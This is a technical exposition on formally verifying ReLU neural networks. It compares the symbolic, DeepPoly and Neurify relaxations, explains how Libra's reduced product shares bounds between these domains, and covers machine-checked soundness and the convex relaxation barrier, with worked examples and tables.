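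Suppose that a later neuron computes r − cx, with c between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0, at x = 0. A domain that uses r ≥ λx computes the minimum of (λ − c)x instead, which lies below the true one by

(λ − c)·(−l) if λ ≥ c, and (c − λ)·u if λ ≤ c.

This error is zero only if λ = c. The three quantities in the proof are the cases c = 0, c = 1 and c = 2/3. The case c = 1 covers the maximum of x − r because it is the negative of the minimum of r − x. For negative c the best choice is λ = 0, and for c above 1 it is λ = 1.

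Each domain fixes λ as soon as it reaches the ReLU, using only l and u, but c depends on the weights of later layers and on the other paths by which x reaches the later neuron. Several later neurons can also use the same r with different values of c, as y₁, y₂ and y₃ do, and then no single λ is best for all of them. A verifier can optimise the slopes for the property it is checking, but none of these three domains does that.

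DeepPoly's rule minimises the area of the relaxation for one neuron. The area between the ReLU and the line λx is

λl²/2 + (1 − λ)u²/2.

The area is linear in λ, so it is always smallest at λ = 0 or λ = 1. For the range [−1, 2], the area is 2 with λ = 0, 1 with Neurify's slope and 0.5 with λ = 1, so DeepPoly chooses λ = 1. But the area gives equal weight to the gap at every x, while the computed minimum of r depends only on the gap at x = −1, where DeepPoly's line is furthest from the ReLU. DeepPoly's relaxation therefore has the smallest area but gives the worst of the three bounds for y₁.

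If c can be anything between 0 and 1, Neurify's slope of λ = 2/3 gives the smallest worst-case error for this neuron. That error is 2/3, compared with 2 for λ = 0 and 1 for λ = 1. Neurify is never the worst of the three domains in the proof, but it is exact only for the quantity whose c matches its slope.

The ranking can also change with the input range. If x lies in [−2, 1] instead, DeepPoly's area rule gives r ≥ 0, and Neurify's slope becomes 1/3. For the maximum of x − r, DeepPoly now gives 1 and Neurify gives 2/3, although DeepPoly was exact on the original range. The same neuron can have quite different ranges in different parts of the input space, so a verifier that splits the space can't rely on one domain being best in every part.

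The triangle relaxation keeps both r ≥ 0 and r ≥ x, and it gives the exact answer for all three quantities. DeepPoly drops one of these two lower bounds to keep the analysis small.

Even the triangle is not exact in general. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which functions ReLU networks can express while a given relaxation still analyzes the networks exactly. For functions of one input, more advanced relaxations allow a larger class. For functions of several inputs, the paper proves that even with the most precise single-neuron relaxations, no network can express the class of convex, monotone, continuous piecewise linear functions and still be analyzed exactly. This loss comes from relaxing each neuron separately, so a better slope can't remove all of it.

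### Why Neurify can lose to an older method

Mazzucato and Urban remark that people believe Neurify to be strictly superior to its predecessor, ReluVal, but that the symbolic domain beat Neurify in some of their experiments. The belief is understandable, since *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* describes Neurify as a direct extension of ReluVal with a tighter relaxation. Where ReluVal uses the constant u as the upper bound, Neurify uses a line that never rises above u, so its upper bound is never looser and is often tighter.

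On the lower side, however, neither bound is always tighter, because Neurify's line is above ReluVal's constant 0 for positive x and below it for negative x. Neurify is more precise when the bound on a later neuron can use the relation between r and x, as in y₃. When that bound depends only on r being nonnegative, as in y₁, Neurify can be less precise even than ReluVal, whose lower bound for y₁ is 0 while Neurify's is −2/3.

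The symbolic domain generally did well on Mazzucato and Urban's three smallest networks. They think the likely cause is again that DeepPoly and Neurify sometimes produce negative lower bounds, while the symbolic domain always sets the bound to zero. They did not run an experiment to isolate this cause. The one-neuron example shows that the effect exists, but not how much of the difference in their results it explains.

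Mazzucato and Urban treat ReluVal as an implementation of the symbolic domain, but ReluVal lacks the fresh variables, which help when r reaches a later neuron by two paths. Let one neuron compute p = r + 1 and another q = r + 2, with x again in [−1, 2]. Both are always active, and the next layer computes p − q, which is always −1. The methods give these bounds:

- ReluVal has p in [1, 3] and q in [2, 4], so it puts the difference in [−3, 1].
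- Neurify has p between 2x/3 + 1 and 2x/3 + 5/3, and q between 2x/3 + 2 and 2x/3 + 8/3. The x terms cancel, which leaves [−5/3, −1/3].
- The symbolic domain computes (s + 1) − (s + 2) = −1, which is exact.

Here Neurify is more precise than ReluVal but less precise than the symbolic domain. It loses precision because the gap between its two lines for r counts once for p and once for q, not because of negative lower bounds. DeepPoly's back-substitution also gives exactly −1.

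### What the original papers claimed

The Neurify paper's precision comparisons with ReluVal and plain intervals are averages. Wang and colleagues call the relaxation "the tightest achievable", but their proof covers only the maximum distance at one neuron. Later bounds are not always tighter, as y₁ shows.

Neurify was faster than ReluVal on 14 of 15 ACAS Xu properties, but on the remaining one it took 0.13 seconds and ReluVal took 0.104. Like the average speed-up, this comparison is weak evidence about the domains alone, and these two times are very short.

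In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly is "always more precise" on their benchmarks than the earlier tools AI2 and DeepZ, which both use zonotopes, and Fast-Lin, which uses linear bounds. The claim covers every network they tested, but they don't prove it for all networks.

Most of their results support it, some by a wide margin. On a fully connected MNIST network with 1,810 hidden units, where each pixel could change by up to 0.01, DeepPoly proved robustness for 69% of the images and DeepZ for 46%. But the word "always" is too strong even for the paper's own results. On a large convolutional MNIST network, the two tools compared as follows:

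| Allowed change per pixel | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 43% |

The difference at 0.2 is about one image, since the test used at most 100 images. DeepZ was also slightly ahead on a smaller convolutional MNIST network for changes up to 0.10, but DeepPoly led by 70% to 53% at 0.12. A small convolutional network for CIFAR10, a set of colour images, showed the same pattern. The researchers had trained all of these networks with DiffAI, which uses zonotope bounds. This may favour a zonotope verifier, although Singh and colleagues do not test this.

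Neither paper compares DeepPoly with Neurify. The results for DeepZ are the closest substitute, because DeepZ's relaxation resembles Neurify's. Singh and colleagues state that DeepZ and Fast-Lin have the same precision on fully connected ReLU networks, and Wang and colleagues describe Fast-Lin's relaxation as similar to Neurify's. In the first example, the zonotope analysis gives x₆ a lower bound of −0.29, the same as Neurify's line gives for the range [−0.7, 0.5]. The substitute is imperfect because Neurify relaxes its lower and upper expressions separately in deeper layers, while DeepZ keeps terms that can cancel later.

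Later work has drawn on all three approaches. The verifier in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) combines fresh variables with Neurify's separate relaxations and a ReLU rule that adapts to the neuron's range, as DeepPoly's does. It uses heuristics to choose how many fresh variables to introduce in each layer and for which neurons. If one pass through the network is inconclusive, the verifier splits the input region.

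## How a reduced product makes the domains share bounds

In the one-neuron proof, each domain's bounds showed only one of the three stable ReLUs to be stable. Running the domains separately and keeping the best bound for each neuron doesn't fix this, because each domain has already computed its later bounds from its own looser ones. If the domains exchange bounds before they treat the ReLUs, all three ReLUs are stable in every domain. A reduced product organises this exchange. Cousot and Cousot (1979) introduced the construction for general program analysis in *Systematic Design of Program Analysis Frameworks*.

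### Direct and reduced products

Take two domains with concretisation maps γ₁ and γ₂. A product of the two describes a set by a pair ⟨a₁, a₂⟩, and the pair covers only the points that both parts cover:

γ(⟨a₁, a₂⟩) = γ₁(a₁) ∩ γ₂(a₂).

In a direct product, each domain computes every step from its own part of the pair, and the analysis intersects the two parts only at the end. As Nečas (2023) points out in *Reduced Product in Abstract Interpretation*, this is no more precise than running the analyses independently.

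A reduced product adds a reduction operator, σ. It replaces each part with the smallest description that its domain has for the points covered by the pair. If c = γ(⟨a₁, a₂⟩), then

σ(⟨a₁, a₂⟩) = ⟨α₁(c), α₂(c)⟩.

This reduction does not change the set of points the pair covers, so it loses no possible value. But it gives each domain a tighter description for the next step of the analysis.

*Synthesizing Abstract Transformers for Reduced-Product Domains* (2024) illustrates this with two artificial domains for integers. One stores intervals with odd ends, and the other stores intervals with even ends. The pair ⟨[3, 9], [−2, 6]⟩ represents the integers that lie in both intervals, which are 3, 4, 5 and 6. The smallest odd-ended interval containing them is [3, 7] and the smallest even-ended one is [2, 6], so the reduction gives ⟨[3, 7], [2, 6]⟩. The even interval's upper bound of 6 lowers the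 odd interval's upper bound from 9 to 7, and the odd interval's lower bound of 3 raises the even interval's lower bound from −2 to 2.

In the same two domains, the best description of the number 5 is ⟨[5, 5], [4, 6]⟩. Suppose a program adds 1. In the direct product, the odd domain gets [6, 6] and must widen it to [5, 7], while the even domain gets [5, 7] and must widen it to [4, 8]. Together they allow 5, 6 and 7. A transformer for the reduced product can instead compute each part from the other. Adding 1 to [4, 6] gives the odd-ended interval [5, 7], and adding 1 to [5, 5] gives the even-ended interval [6, 6]. Only 6 lies in both. After three increments, the direct product allows every number from 5 to 11, while the reduced product allows only 8.

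Applying σ to the direct product's result wouldn't help here, since ⟨[5, 7], [4, 8]⟩ is already the smallest pair for 5, 6 and 7. The added precision comes from a transformer that uses both parts of its input. A ReLU transformer can become more precise in the same way, because its relaxation depends on l and u, and another domain may have computed tighter values for them.

In other cases, reduction between two steps is enough. Nečas gives an example with a sign domain and a parity domain. A program sets x to 0, divides it by 2 and adds 1. The parity domain loses the parity of x after the division, but the sign domain still has x = 0. The reduction uses this to set the parity to "even", so the parity domain gets "odd" after the addition. Without the reduction, the analysis ends with x ≥ 0 and no parity. By then, neither domain retains the fact that x was 0 before the addition, so intersecting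 their final results cannot recover it.

### Full and partial reduction

The operator σ above performs a full reduction, since it extracts everything that the pair implies for each domain. Real analyzers rarely do this because they can't compute the set c. According to Nečas, they use rules that approximate σ from above, in which the domains exchange messages in an agreed format and each domain refines itself with what it receives. With three or more domains, tools often reduce them pair by pair, either until nothing changes or in a fixed order, as the static analyzer Astrée does. Such a partial reduction is still sound if every message is true of all possible values, but it is less precise than a full reduction.

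For DeepPoly and Neurify, the set c is a polyhedron because both domains describe neurons by linear inequalities. Finding the tightest interval for a neuron requires two linear programs, one to minimise its value and one to maximise it, subject to all the inequalities of both domains. Each program has the inputs and earlier neurons as variables. A network with 1,800 hidden ReLUs would need 3,600 linear programs, and the verifier would have to solve them again for every piece of a split input region.

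Instead of solving such a linear program exactly, DeepPoly uses back-substitution, which *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) describes as an approximate solution. Back-substitution is fast because every neuron has only one lower and one upper expression. When several domains contribute expressions, the analysis must choose which ones to substitute.

A linear program would add the ability to combine inequalities from different domains, as the ReLU from the one-neuron proof shows. With x in [−1, 2] and r = ReLU(x), let a later neuron compute r − x/2. Its true minimum is 0, at x = 0. The symbolic domain gives the lower bound −1, DeepPoly gives −1/2, and Neurify gives the tightest, −1/6. But the symbolic domain contributes r ≥ 0 and DeepPoly contributes r ≥ x, and averaging these gives r ≥ x/2, which yields the exact bound 0. None of the domains stores this inequality, but a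 linear programming solver in effect finds the weights for such an average.

The formula for σ also assumes that each domain has a smallest description for any set of points. DeepPoly has none for an unstable ReLU. The region with r ≥ 0 and the region with r ≥ x both contain the graph, but neither contains the other, and no single linear lower bound is at least as tight as both. A full reduction is therefore well defined for DeepPoly's concrete bounds but not for its linear expressions.

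### Libra's reduction step

Libra uses a partial reduction in which the domains exchange only concrete bounds. Mazzucato and Urban built it as a generic component that accepts any selection of Libra's domains. For one input region, the analysis works as follows:

1. Every domain starts from the same box of inputs.
2. Each domain computes the next affine layer by its own method and obtains concrete bounds for every neuron.
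3. For each neuron, the product takes the largest of the lower bounds as l and the smallest of the upper bounds as u.
4. It returns l and u to every domain.
5. Each domain applies its own ReLU transformer with these values, and the analysis continues with step 2 until it reaches the outputs.

In step 3, the symbolic domain and DeepPoly each contribute their pair [l, u]. Mazzucato and Urban's conference slides show that Neurify contributes two of its four numbers, l_low (the minimum of its lower expression) and u_up (the maximum of its upper expression). These are valid bounds because the neuron's value always lies between the two expressions.

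Neurify cannot soundly send the maximum of its lower expression as an upper bound, or the minimum of its upper expression as a lower bound. For x₂₂ in the toy network, the lower expression ranges over [−0.388, 0.789] and the upper expression over [−0.215, 0.962], while the neuron's true range is about [−0.375, 0.907]. With an upper bound of 0.789 or a lower bound of −0.215, the product would exclude values that the network produces.

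Soundness then follows by induction over the layers. Suppose that all constraints in all domains hold for the true values up to some layer. The affine transformers are sound, so every interval in step 2 contains the neuron's true values, and so does their intersection. Each ReLU transformer is sound whenever its input lies between l and u, regardless of which domain computed these bounds, so its output constraints also hold. If the input region contains at least one point, the intersection can't be empty, so an empty intersection in an implementation would mean a bug or a rounding error.

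Two details need more care. The first concerns Neurify, because Mazzucato and Urban state what it sends but not how it stores what it receives. The obvious choice is to raise l_low to l and lower u_up to u wherever the received values are tighter. After that, l_low and u_up describe the neuron and no longer the exact ranges of Neurify's expressions, but the relaxation stays sound:

- If l ≥ 0 the ReLU is active, so both expressions pass through unchanged. If u ≤ 0 the output is 0.
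- Otherwise, a lower expression that crosses zero gets a slope between 0 and 1, and every such slope gives a valid lower bound.
- An upper expression that crosses zero gets a line through (l_up, 0) and (u, u). This line is above the ReLU wherever the expression is at most u. Where the expression exceeds u, so does the line, while the neuron itself never does.

Bounds received from another domain can break DeepPoly's invariant that the box of concrete bounds contains every point its linear expressions allow. In the toy network, DeepPoly's lower expression for x₂₁ falls to −0.012, but the product sets the concrete lower bound to 0. The analysis stays sound because every inequality still holds for the network's actual values. Breaking the invariant can still affect precision, since a tighter interval doesn't always lead to a better relaxation.

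The domains need to exchange bounds only once per layer. After step 4, they all hold the same interval for each neuron, and recomputing the affine layer would not change it, because that computation uses only bounds on earlier neurons. A tight bound on a later neuron also never narrows the bounds on an earlier one.

### The toy network again

The second layer of the toy network gives the following intersection over the unit square:

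| | x₂₁ | x₂₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0 (intervals, symbolic domain) | −0.388 (Neurify) |
| Upper bound | 2.309 (DeepPoly, Neurify) | 0.962 (DeepPoly, Neurify) |
| True range | [0.014, 2.275] | [−0.375, 0.907] |

No single domain has all four of these bounds. The ReLU on x₂₁ is now active in every domain, so the product has three unstable ReLUs, the same number as intervals, and it also has the tighter upper bounds.

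In this network, however, sharing has no further effect at the output. The symbolic domain bounds the difference between the two class scores by [−1.985, 0.900], and DeepPoly bounds it by about [−1.846, 0.942]. Intersecting these two results at the end gives [−1.846, 0.900], and the reduced product of all three domains gives the same interval to three decimals. The unnecessary relaxation of x₂₁ loses very little precision because the lower bound of x₂₁ was only slightly below zero.

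### Sharing early and intersecting at the end

In a slightly different network, it matters when the domains share bounds. Let x lie in [−1, 2] again, and apply two ReLUs in a row, so that z = ReLU(x) and p = ReLU(z). The second ReLU changes nothing because z is never negative. A later neuron computes x − p, with x carried forward by a neuron that is always active, as before. This difference equals x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so its true minimum is −1.

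DeepPoly has z ≥ x as its only lower bound on z, so it computes the range [−1, 2] for the input of the second ReLU and relaxes that ReLU as well. Its two upper lines are

z ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) and p ≤ (2/3)(z + 1).

Substituting the first into the second gives p ≤ (4/9)x + 10/9, so x − p ≥ (5/9)x − 10/9. At x = −1 this lower bound is −5/3.

The symbolic domain replaces z with a fresh variable s between 0 and 2. It correctly treats the second ReLU as active, so p = s. But it does not relate s to x, so its lower bound for x − s is −1 − 2 = −3. A direct product of the two domains keeps the better bound, −5/3.

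In the reduced product, the symbolic domain supplies the lower bound 0 for z, the input of the second ReLU, before DeepPoly relaxes that ReLU. DeepPoly then treats the ReLU as active, so p = z ≤ (2/3)(x + 1). This gives x − p ≥ x/3 − 2/3, so the lower bound on x − p is −1, at x = −1. This bound is exact, and neither domain could reach it alone because it requires both the sign of z from the symbolic domain and the relation between z and x from DeepPoly.

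The example is a weaker argument for these two particular domains than it looks. The only missing fact is z ≥ 0, which plain intervals would supply with much less computation. Neurify gets −1 on its own, because its upper expression for z, (2/3)(x + 1), is never negative on this range and so passes through the second ReLU unchanged.

Neurify does benefit if a later neuron computes p − (2/3)x in the same network. The true minimum is 0. Neurify's lower expression for z is (2/3)x, which crosses zero, so the second ReLU multiplies it by another factor of 2/3. This leaves p ≥ (4/9)x and a lower bound of −4/9, at x = 2. If Neurify receives the bound z ≥ 0, it keeps p ≥ (2/3)x and the result is exactly 0. The bounds for both quantities are:

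| Analysis | Lower bound of x − p | Lower bound of p − (2/3)x |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic domain | −3 | −4/3 |
| DeepPoly | −5/3 | −1/3 |
| Neurify | −1 | −4/9 |
| All three, intersected at the end | −1 | −1/3 |
| All three, reduced product | −1 | 0 |
| True minimum | −1 | 0 |

So sharing bounds early can give tighter results than intersecting them at the end, even when all three domains are used. Here too, intervals could have supplied the missing bound. A milder form of this situation is common, although nobody would design a network that applies two ReLUs in a row to the same value. Any neuron that adds ReLU outputs with positive weights, as x₂₁ does, is nonnegative for the same reason, and DeepPoly and Neurify can fail to derive this bound.

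### What the exchange costs

Almost all the computation goes into running the domains rather than comparing their bounds. With k domains and n neurons in a layer, step 3 takes about 2(k − 1)n comparisons, whereas even intervals need two multiplications for every weight. One pass of the product therefore takes about as long as the domains' separate passes combined, or as long as the slowest pass if the domains run in parallel. Parallel runs have to synchronize at every layer, because no domain can relax a ReLU until the others' bounds are available.

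One pass of DeepPoly takes more operations than one pass of Neurify when the network has more neurons than inputs. Including intervals with DeepPoly adds very few operations by comparison and can supply a missing lower bound of 0, so that bound alone doesn't justify including a second domain that takes many operations.

Sharing also saves some work. When another domain proves a ReLU stable, the symbolic domain introduces no fresh variable for it, so later symbolic expressions are shorter. If the verifier splits the input region, tighter bounds can also reduce the number of pieces, which may save more time than the slower pass adds.

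The product is easy to extend because its domains exchange only concrete bounds. Nečas remarks that adding a domain to a reduced product normally means redesigning the reduction. In Libra, a new domain only has to implement an interface for sending and receiving concrete bounds, and the product can then combine it with any of the others.

### Exchanging symbolic bounds

Concrete bounds carry no information about how neurons depend on each other. Mazzucato and Urban planned a "smarter reduced product" that would exchange symbolic bounds as well. A sum over two ReLUs shows what this could gain. Let x₁ and x₂ vary independently over [−1, 2], let r₁ and r₂ be their ReLUs, and let a later neuron compute

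y = r₁ + r₂ − x₂.

The true minimum of r₁ + r₂ − x₂ is 0, because r₁ is never negative and r₂ is never less than x₂. The symbolic domain's lower bound is exact for r₁ but is −2 for r₂ − x₂, so its bound on the sum is −2. DeepPoly's is exact for r₂ − x₂ but is −1 for r₁, so its bound on the sum is −1. Neurify's is −2/3 for each part, so its bound on the sum is −4/3.

Libra's exchange of bounds can't improve on −1. The ranges of x₁ and x₂ are already exact, so exchanging them before the ReLUs doesn't help, and afterwards the product can only take the tightest of the domains' bounds on the total. If the domains could exchange inequalities, one of them could combine r₁ ≥ 0 from the symbolic domain with r₂ ≥ x₂ from DeepPoly and get the exact bound 0.

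The domains' expressions use different variables, but translating between them is not the main difficulty. DeepPoly can use expressions in any earlier neurons, including the network inputs, so it can use Neurify's expressions. Each fresh variable in the symbolic domain stands for the output of one ReLU, so DeepPoly can replace the variable with that neuron. In the other direction, Neurify needs expressions in the inputs, and DeepPoly can produce these by back-substitution.

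Choosing among the expressions is harder. If p ReLUs each have three lower expressions, a neuron that adds their outputs has 3ᵖ possible lower bounds. DeepPoly avoids this growth by keeping only one expression per ReLU. In the example above, the best choice is obvious because the two ReLUs have independent inputs. When ReLUs share inputs, the best expression for one depends on the choice for the others. A practical exchange would have to limit the number of expressions and use a heuristic to select them, or call a linear programming solver for the neurons that matter most.

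*ConstraintFlow* presents a language for writing verifiers and touches on the same idea within a single domain. One of its examples declares, in one statement, a domain that stores two lower and two upper linear expressions per neuron. Singh, Sarita and colleagues suggest that this domain could help verifiers such as DeepPoly, which have several valid expressions to choose from, but they give no transformers for it and don't measure its precision.

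### Finding transformers automatically

A transformer that uses the other domains' descriptions is harder to design than one that works alone. SAFE_str, a framework for analyzing strings in JavaScript programs, combines several domains, but its developers used direct-product transformers for five of its six string operations. *Synthesizing Abstract Transformers for Reduced-Product Domains* presents Amurth2, a tool that searches for better ones. For four of the six operations, it found transformers more precise than the handwritten ones.

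The user gives Amurth2 the operation as a logical formula and, for each domain, a small language for writing the transformer. The tool then alternates between two kinds of counterexample. If a candidate transformer misses a value that the operation can produce, the tool has to enlarge the candidate's result. If another sound candidate excludes a value that the current one includes, the tool tries to shrink the current one's result. Every domain must cover all the values the operation can produce, so a missed value applies to all of them. Only one domain has to exclude an unnecessary value, so Amurth2 keeps examples of unnecessary values separately for each domain.

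Searching for all the transformers at once takes too long, so Amurth2 improves one domain's transformer at a time while holding the others fixed. For addition on odd and even intervals, this took about half an hour, while the group's earlier tool, applied to the whole product, had found nothing after 10 hours. Improving one domain at a time could in principle miss gains that require changing two transformers together, but in the experiments every result was the most precise that the languages allowed.

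The paper also explains why combining the best transformer for each domain may not give the best product. For example, two domains might each enclose a disc in a square that is either upright or turned by 45 degrees. Both orientations are equally good for a single domain. If both squares are upright, the second adds nothing, but if one is turned, their intersection is a smaller octagon.

ReLU relaxations raise the same issue. For x₁₁ in the toy network, DeepPoly's area rule selects r ≥ 0, which the symbolic domain already has. Selecting r ≥ x would add information in a product of the two domains, even though it is the worse choice for DeepPoly alone. Each of Libra's domains applies its usual rule regardless of what the others contain. Amurth2 can't be used directly to make this choice, because it requires every domain to have a best description for each set, and DeepPoly doesn't meet this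 requirement.

### Checking soundness by machine

The soundness argument for Libra's product depends on each ReLU transformer accepting any valid l and u. People usually prove such rules sound by hand, but *ConstraintFlow* describes a language that lets a program check them. A user declares what each neuron stores and which inequalities must hold, and writes the rule for each operation. The DeepPoly specification takes 13 lines. The version printed in the paper always uses r ≥ 0 as the lower bound for an unstable ReLU, so it omits DeepPoly's choice between two lower bounds.

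For each rule, the checker assumes that the declared inequalities hold for the input neurons and that the output neuron has the value the network would compute. It then uses Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to check whether the declared inequalities could fail for the output. The check covers all values of l and u that satisfy the inequalities, including values that DeepPoly's own affine rule would never produce. A ReLU rule that passes therefore remains sound when another domain in the reduced product supplies tighter bounds, while the check would reject a rule that relies on an undeclared DeepPoly invariant.

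Singh, Sarita and colleagues checked DeepPoly's ReLU rule in about one second. The affine rule, for layers of up to 2,048 neurons, took about 30 minutes because back-substitution is a loop whose length depends on the network. The user must supply a statement that stays true throughout the loop, and the checker confirms that it holds at the start and that, if it holds before a step, it still holds afterward. To test the checker, the researchers put random errors into the rules, such as swapping plus and minus or lower and upper bounds, and it found the resulting unsoundness for every operation.

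The first version of the language had no formal definition. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) supply one in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* and prove that their checking procedure, ProveSound, is sound. If ProveSound accepts a set of rules, those rules hold for networks of any architecture within the chosen limits on layer width and expression length. ProveSound covers all these networks by reasoning about a small symbolic network that starts with only the neurons a rule refers to, and adding more only when the rule needs them.

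The 2025 version also covers domains that store both linear bounds and expressions in bounded symbolic variables for the same neuron, so a user can write a combination of the two as one domain. It also covers rules that call an external solver to minimise an expression under given constraints. ProveSound checks such a rule without running the solver. It assumes only that the returned number is no larger than the expression wherever the constraints hold, which is all that soundness requires. In principle, a user could therefore specify a full reduction of the concrete bounds by linear programming and have it checked.

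The 2025 paper names DeepPoly and intervals, among other verifiers, but not Neurify or Libra's product. ProveSound also checks the mathematical rules over real numbers, separately from any implementation. A tool that follows verified rules can still return wrong bounds because of a programming error or rounding in the wrong direction. In a reduced product, a wrong bound would reach every other domain at the next exchange.

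## When sharing bounds makes a result worse, and how tight a product can get

A reduced product can be less precise than one of its members run alone, even when every shared bound is correct. Sharing never widens a neuron's interval, but a tighter interval can lead a domain to choose a relaxation that suits later layers less well.

### A tighter interval can give a looser bound

DeepPoly's area rule uses r ≥ x when u is larger than −l and r ≥ 0 otherwise, so a small change in u can switch it from one to the other. Take an input v in [−0.2, 1.9] and let

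x = 0.9 − ReLU(v) and y = x − ReLU(x),

where an always-active neuron carries x forward, as before. The true range of x is [−1, 0.9], and the true maximum of y is 0.

DeepPoly on its own uses ReLU(v) ≥ v. This gives x ≤ 0.9 − v, so its upper bound for x is 1.1, which is too high. Its lower bound is −1. Since the upper bound is larger in absolute value, the rule selects ReLU(x) ≥ x, which proves y ≤ 0.

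The symbolic domain replaces ReLU(v) with a fresh variable between 0 and 1.9 and gets the exact range for x. In a reduced product, DeepPoly receives u = 0.9. Now u is smaller than −l, so the rule switches to ReLU(x) ≥ 0, and x no longer cancels. DeepPoly's own bound on y rises to 1.1, because back-substitution returns to x ≤ 0.9 − v. The symbolic domain's bound is 0.9, which becomes the result of the product:

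| Analysis | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| Symbolic domain | 0.9 |
| DeepPoly | 0 |
| Both, intersected at the end | 0 |
| Both, reduced product | 0.9 |
| Reduced product with Neurify added | 0.655 |
| True maximum | 0 |

DeepPoly by itself shows that a ReLU applied to y would always be inactive. Both reduced products treat that ReLU as unstable, which could force an additional split in Libra.

Mazzucato and Urban write that exchanging concrete bounds reduces the over-approximation error introduced by the ReLUs. In the example, the exchange reduces the area of DeepPoly's relaxation from 1.05 to 0.855, but the new region does not lie inside the old one. At x = 0.9, the old region requires r ≥ 0.9, while the new one allows r = 0.

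The same effect occurs when a verifier splits the input region. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) demonstrates this for CROWN, whose bounds are the same as DeepPoly's. For a single ReLU, CROWN's lower bound is 0 for inputs in [−3, 2] but −1 for the smaller range [−1, 2]. In the paper's terms, CROWN is not "inclusion-isotonic", meaning that a smaller input box can produce bounds that lie outside those for the larger box. A verifier can avoid this particular loss by also keeping the larger box's bounds, which remain valid for every part of that box.

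The loss shrinks toward zero if the verifier keeps splitting the input box. To prove this, the paper defines a crude interval analysis that maps a ReLU's input range [l, u] to [l, u] whenever u is positive and to [0, 0] otherwise. This analysis is inclusion-isotonic, and the width of its output range shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the input box. CROWN's bounds always lie inside the crude ones, so they converge too.

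*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) also warns that a small change in l or u can greatly change DeepPoly's output bounds. Its remarks on CROWN-IBP suggest that tighter intervals still usually help. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, takes l and u from plain interval analysis and uses DeepPoly's method only for the output. It is not always less precise than DeepPoly, but in experiments its precision lies between that of intervals and DeepPoly.

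### Two remedies

DeepPoly could keep the lower slope it chose when run alone and use the shared bounds only for the upper line. In the example, it would keep ReLU(x) ≥ x and prove y ≤ 0. This cannot make the result worse as long as the ReLU remains unstable, because the new upper line is never above the old one on DeepPoly's own range for x. To guarantee this, the slopes have to come from a separate run without sharing, since exchanges at earlier layers may already have changed DeepPoly's bounds.

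Keeping the slope does not cover every case, because a domain can also lose precision when another domain proves a ReLU stable. Let x and w vary independently over [−1, 2], and let

p = ReLU(x) − x, q = ReLU(w) and y = ReLU(p) + ReLU(q).

The true minimum of y is 0. The symbolic domain represents p as s − x and bounds it by [−2, 3], so it replaces ReLU(p) with a fresh variable that is at least 0 and proves y ≥ 0. DeepPoly proves p ≥ 0, but its relaxation allows ReLU(w) to be as low as −1, so it proves only y ≥ −1.

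In the reduced product, the symbolic domain receives p ≥ 0 from DeepPoly, so it treats the ReLU as active and keeps the expression s − x. Its interval arithmetic still gives this expression a lower bound of −2. Its lower bound on y therefore drops from 0 to −2, and the product returns DeepPoly's −1. DeepPoly can lose precision in the same way if it replaces r ≥ 0 with r = x while its own expression for x still has a negative lower bound.

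Adding plain intervals to the product fixes this example, because interval arithmetic gives y ≥ 0 from the shared ranges [0, 1] for p and [0, 2] for q. Interval arithmetic never gives a looser result for a tighter input, so a product that includes intervals is always at least as precise as intervals alone. The same is not guaranteed for the other domains.

The more general remedy is to also run each domain separately and intersect those results with the product's. The intersection is guaranteed to be at least as tight as each domain's own result, but computing it roughly doubles the running time. A verifier can save most of the extra time by running the domains separately only on regions that the product leaves undecided.

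### The triangle linear program

Sharing bounds cannot worsen the result of a linear program over triangle relaxations, because when a neuron's interval shrinks, the new triangle lies inside the old one. The program's result is also a limit on how tight many products can get.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses a linear program whose variables are the inputs and the values of all neurons before and after their ReLUs. The constraints are the equations of the affine layers, the three inequalities that define the triangle of each unstable ReLU, and the bounds l and u on every ReLU's input. The method finds these bounds layer by layer, solving two programs of the same kind for each neuron. A final program bounds the difference between two class scores.

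On the second layer of the toy network from the fairness example, the program gives [0.014, 2.309] for x₂₁ and [−0.375, 0.962] for x₂₂. The reduced product of all the domains gives [0, 2.309] and [−0.388, 0.962]. The upper bounds agree because they come from the same upper lines. The program's lower bounds are exact here because both neurons add ReLU outputs with positive weights, and the triangle's lower edges coincide with the ReLU.

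A product of intervals, the symbolic domain and DeepPoly cannot be tighter than this linear program. The proof shows by induction over the layers that each neuron's interval in the product contains its interval in the linear program.

1. In the first layer, both are exact.
2. Suppose the claim holds for all earlier neurons, and take any values for them that the linear program allows. Each ReLU's triangle in the program lies inside the triangle over the product's wider interval. That triangle in turn lies inside the region each domain uses: [0, u] for intervals and the symbolic domain, and a region with one lower edge removed for DeepPoly. If the product finds a ReLU stable, so does the program, and both use the same equation. The chosen values therefore satisfy the constraints of every domain.
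3. Each domain's bounds on the next neuron hold for all values that satisfy its constraints. They therefore hold for all values the linear program allows, and so does their intersection.

The argument holds for any lower line r ≥ λx with λ between 0 and 1. It also holds for a product that exchanges these domains' linear inequalities or intersects its results with those of separate runs.

### How much room the barrier leaves

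Salman and colleagues call the limit a convex relaxation barrier. Some verifiers work on the dual problem, assigning a multiplier to each constraint and optimising the multipliers to obtain a bound. Salman and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, among others, the two dual formulations they study reach the same limit as the linear program, so switching to either one does not give a tighter bound.

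To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, the researchers solved the full program on a cluster with 1,000 CPU nodes. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. They measured robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some allowed change to the pixels. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, and a verifier gives an upper bound by proving images robust. The following results are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

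| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver | Triangle program | Greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.17% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
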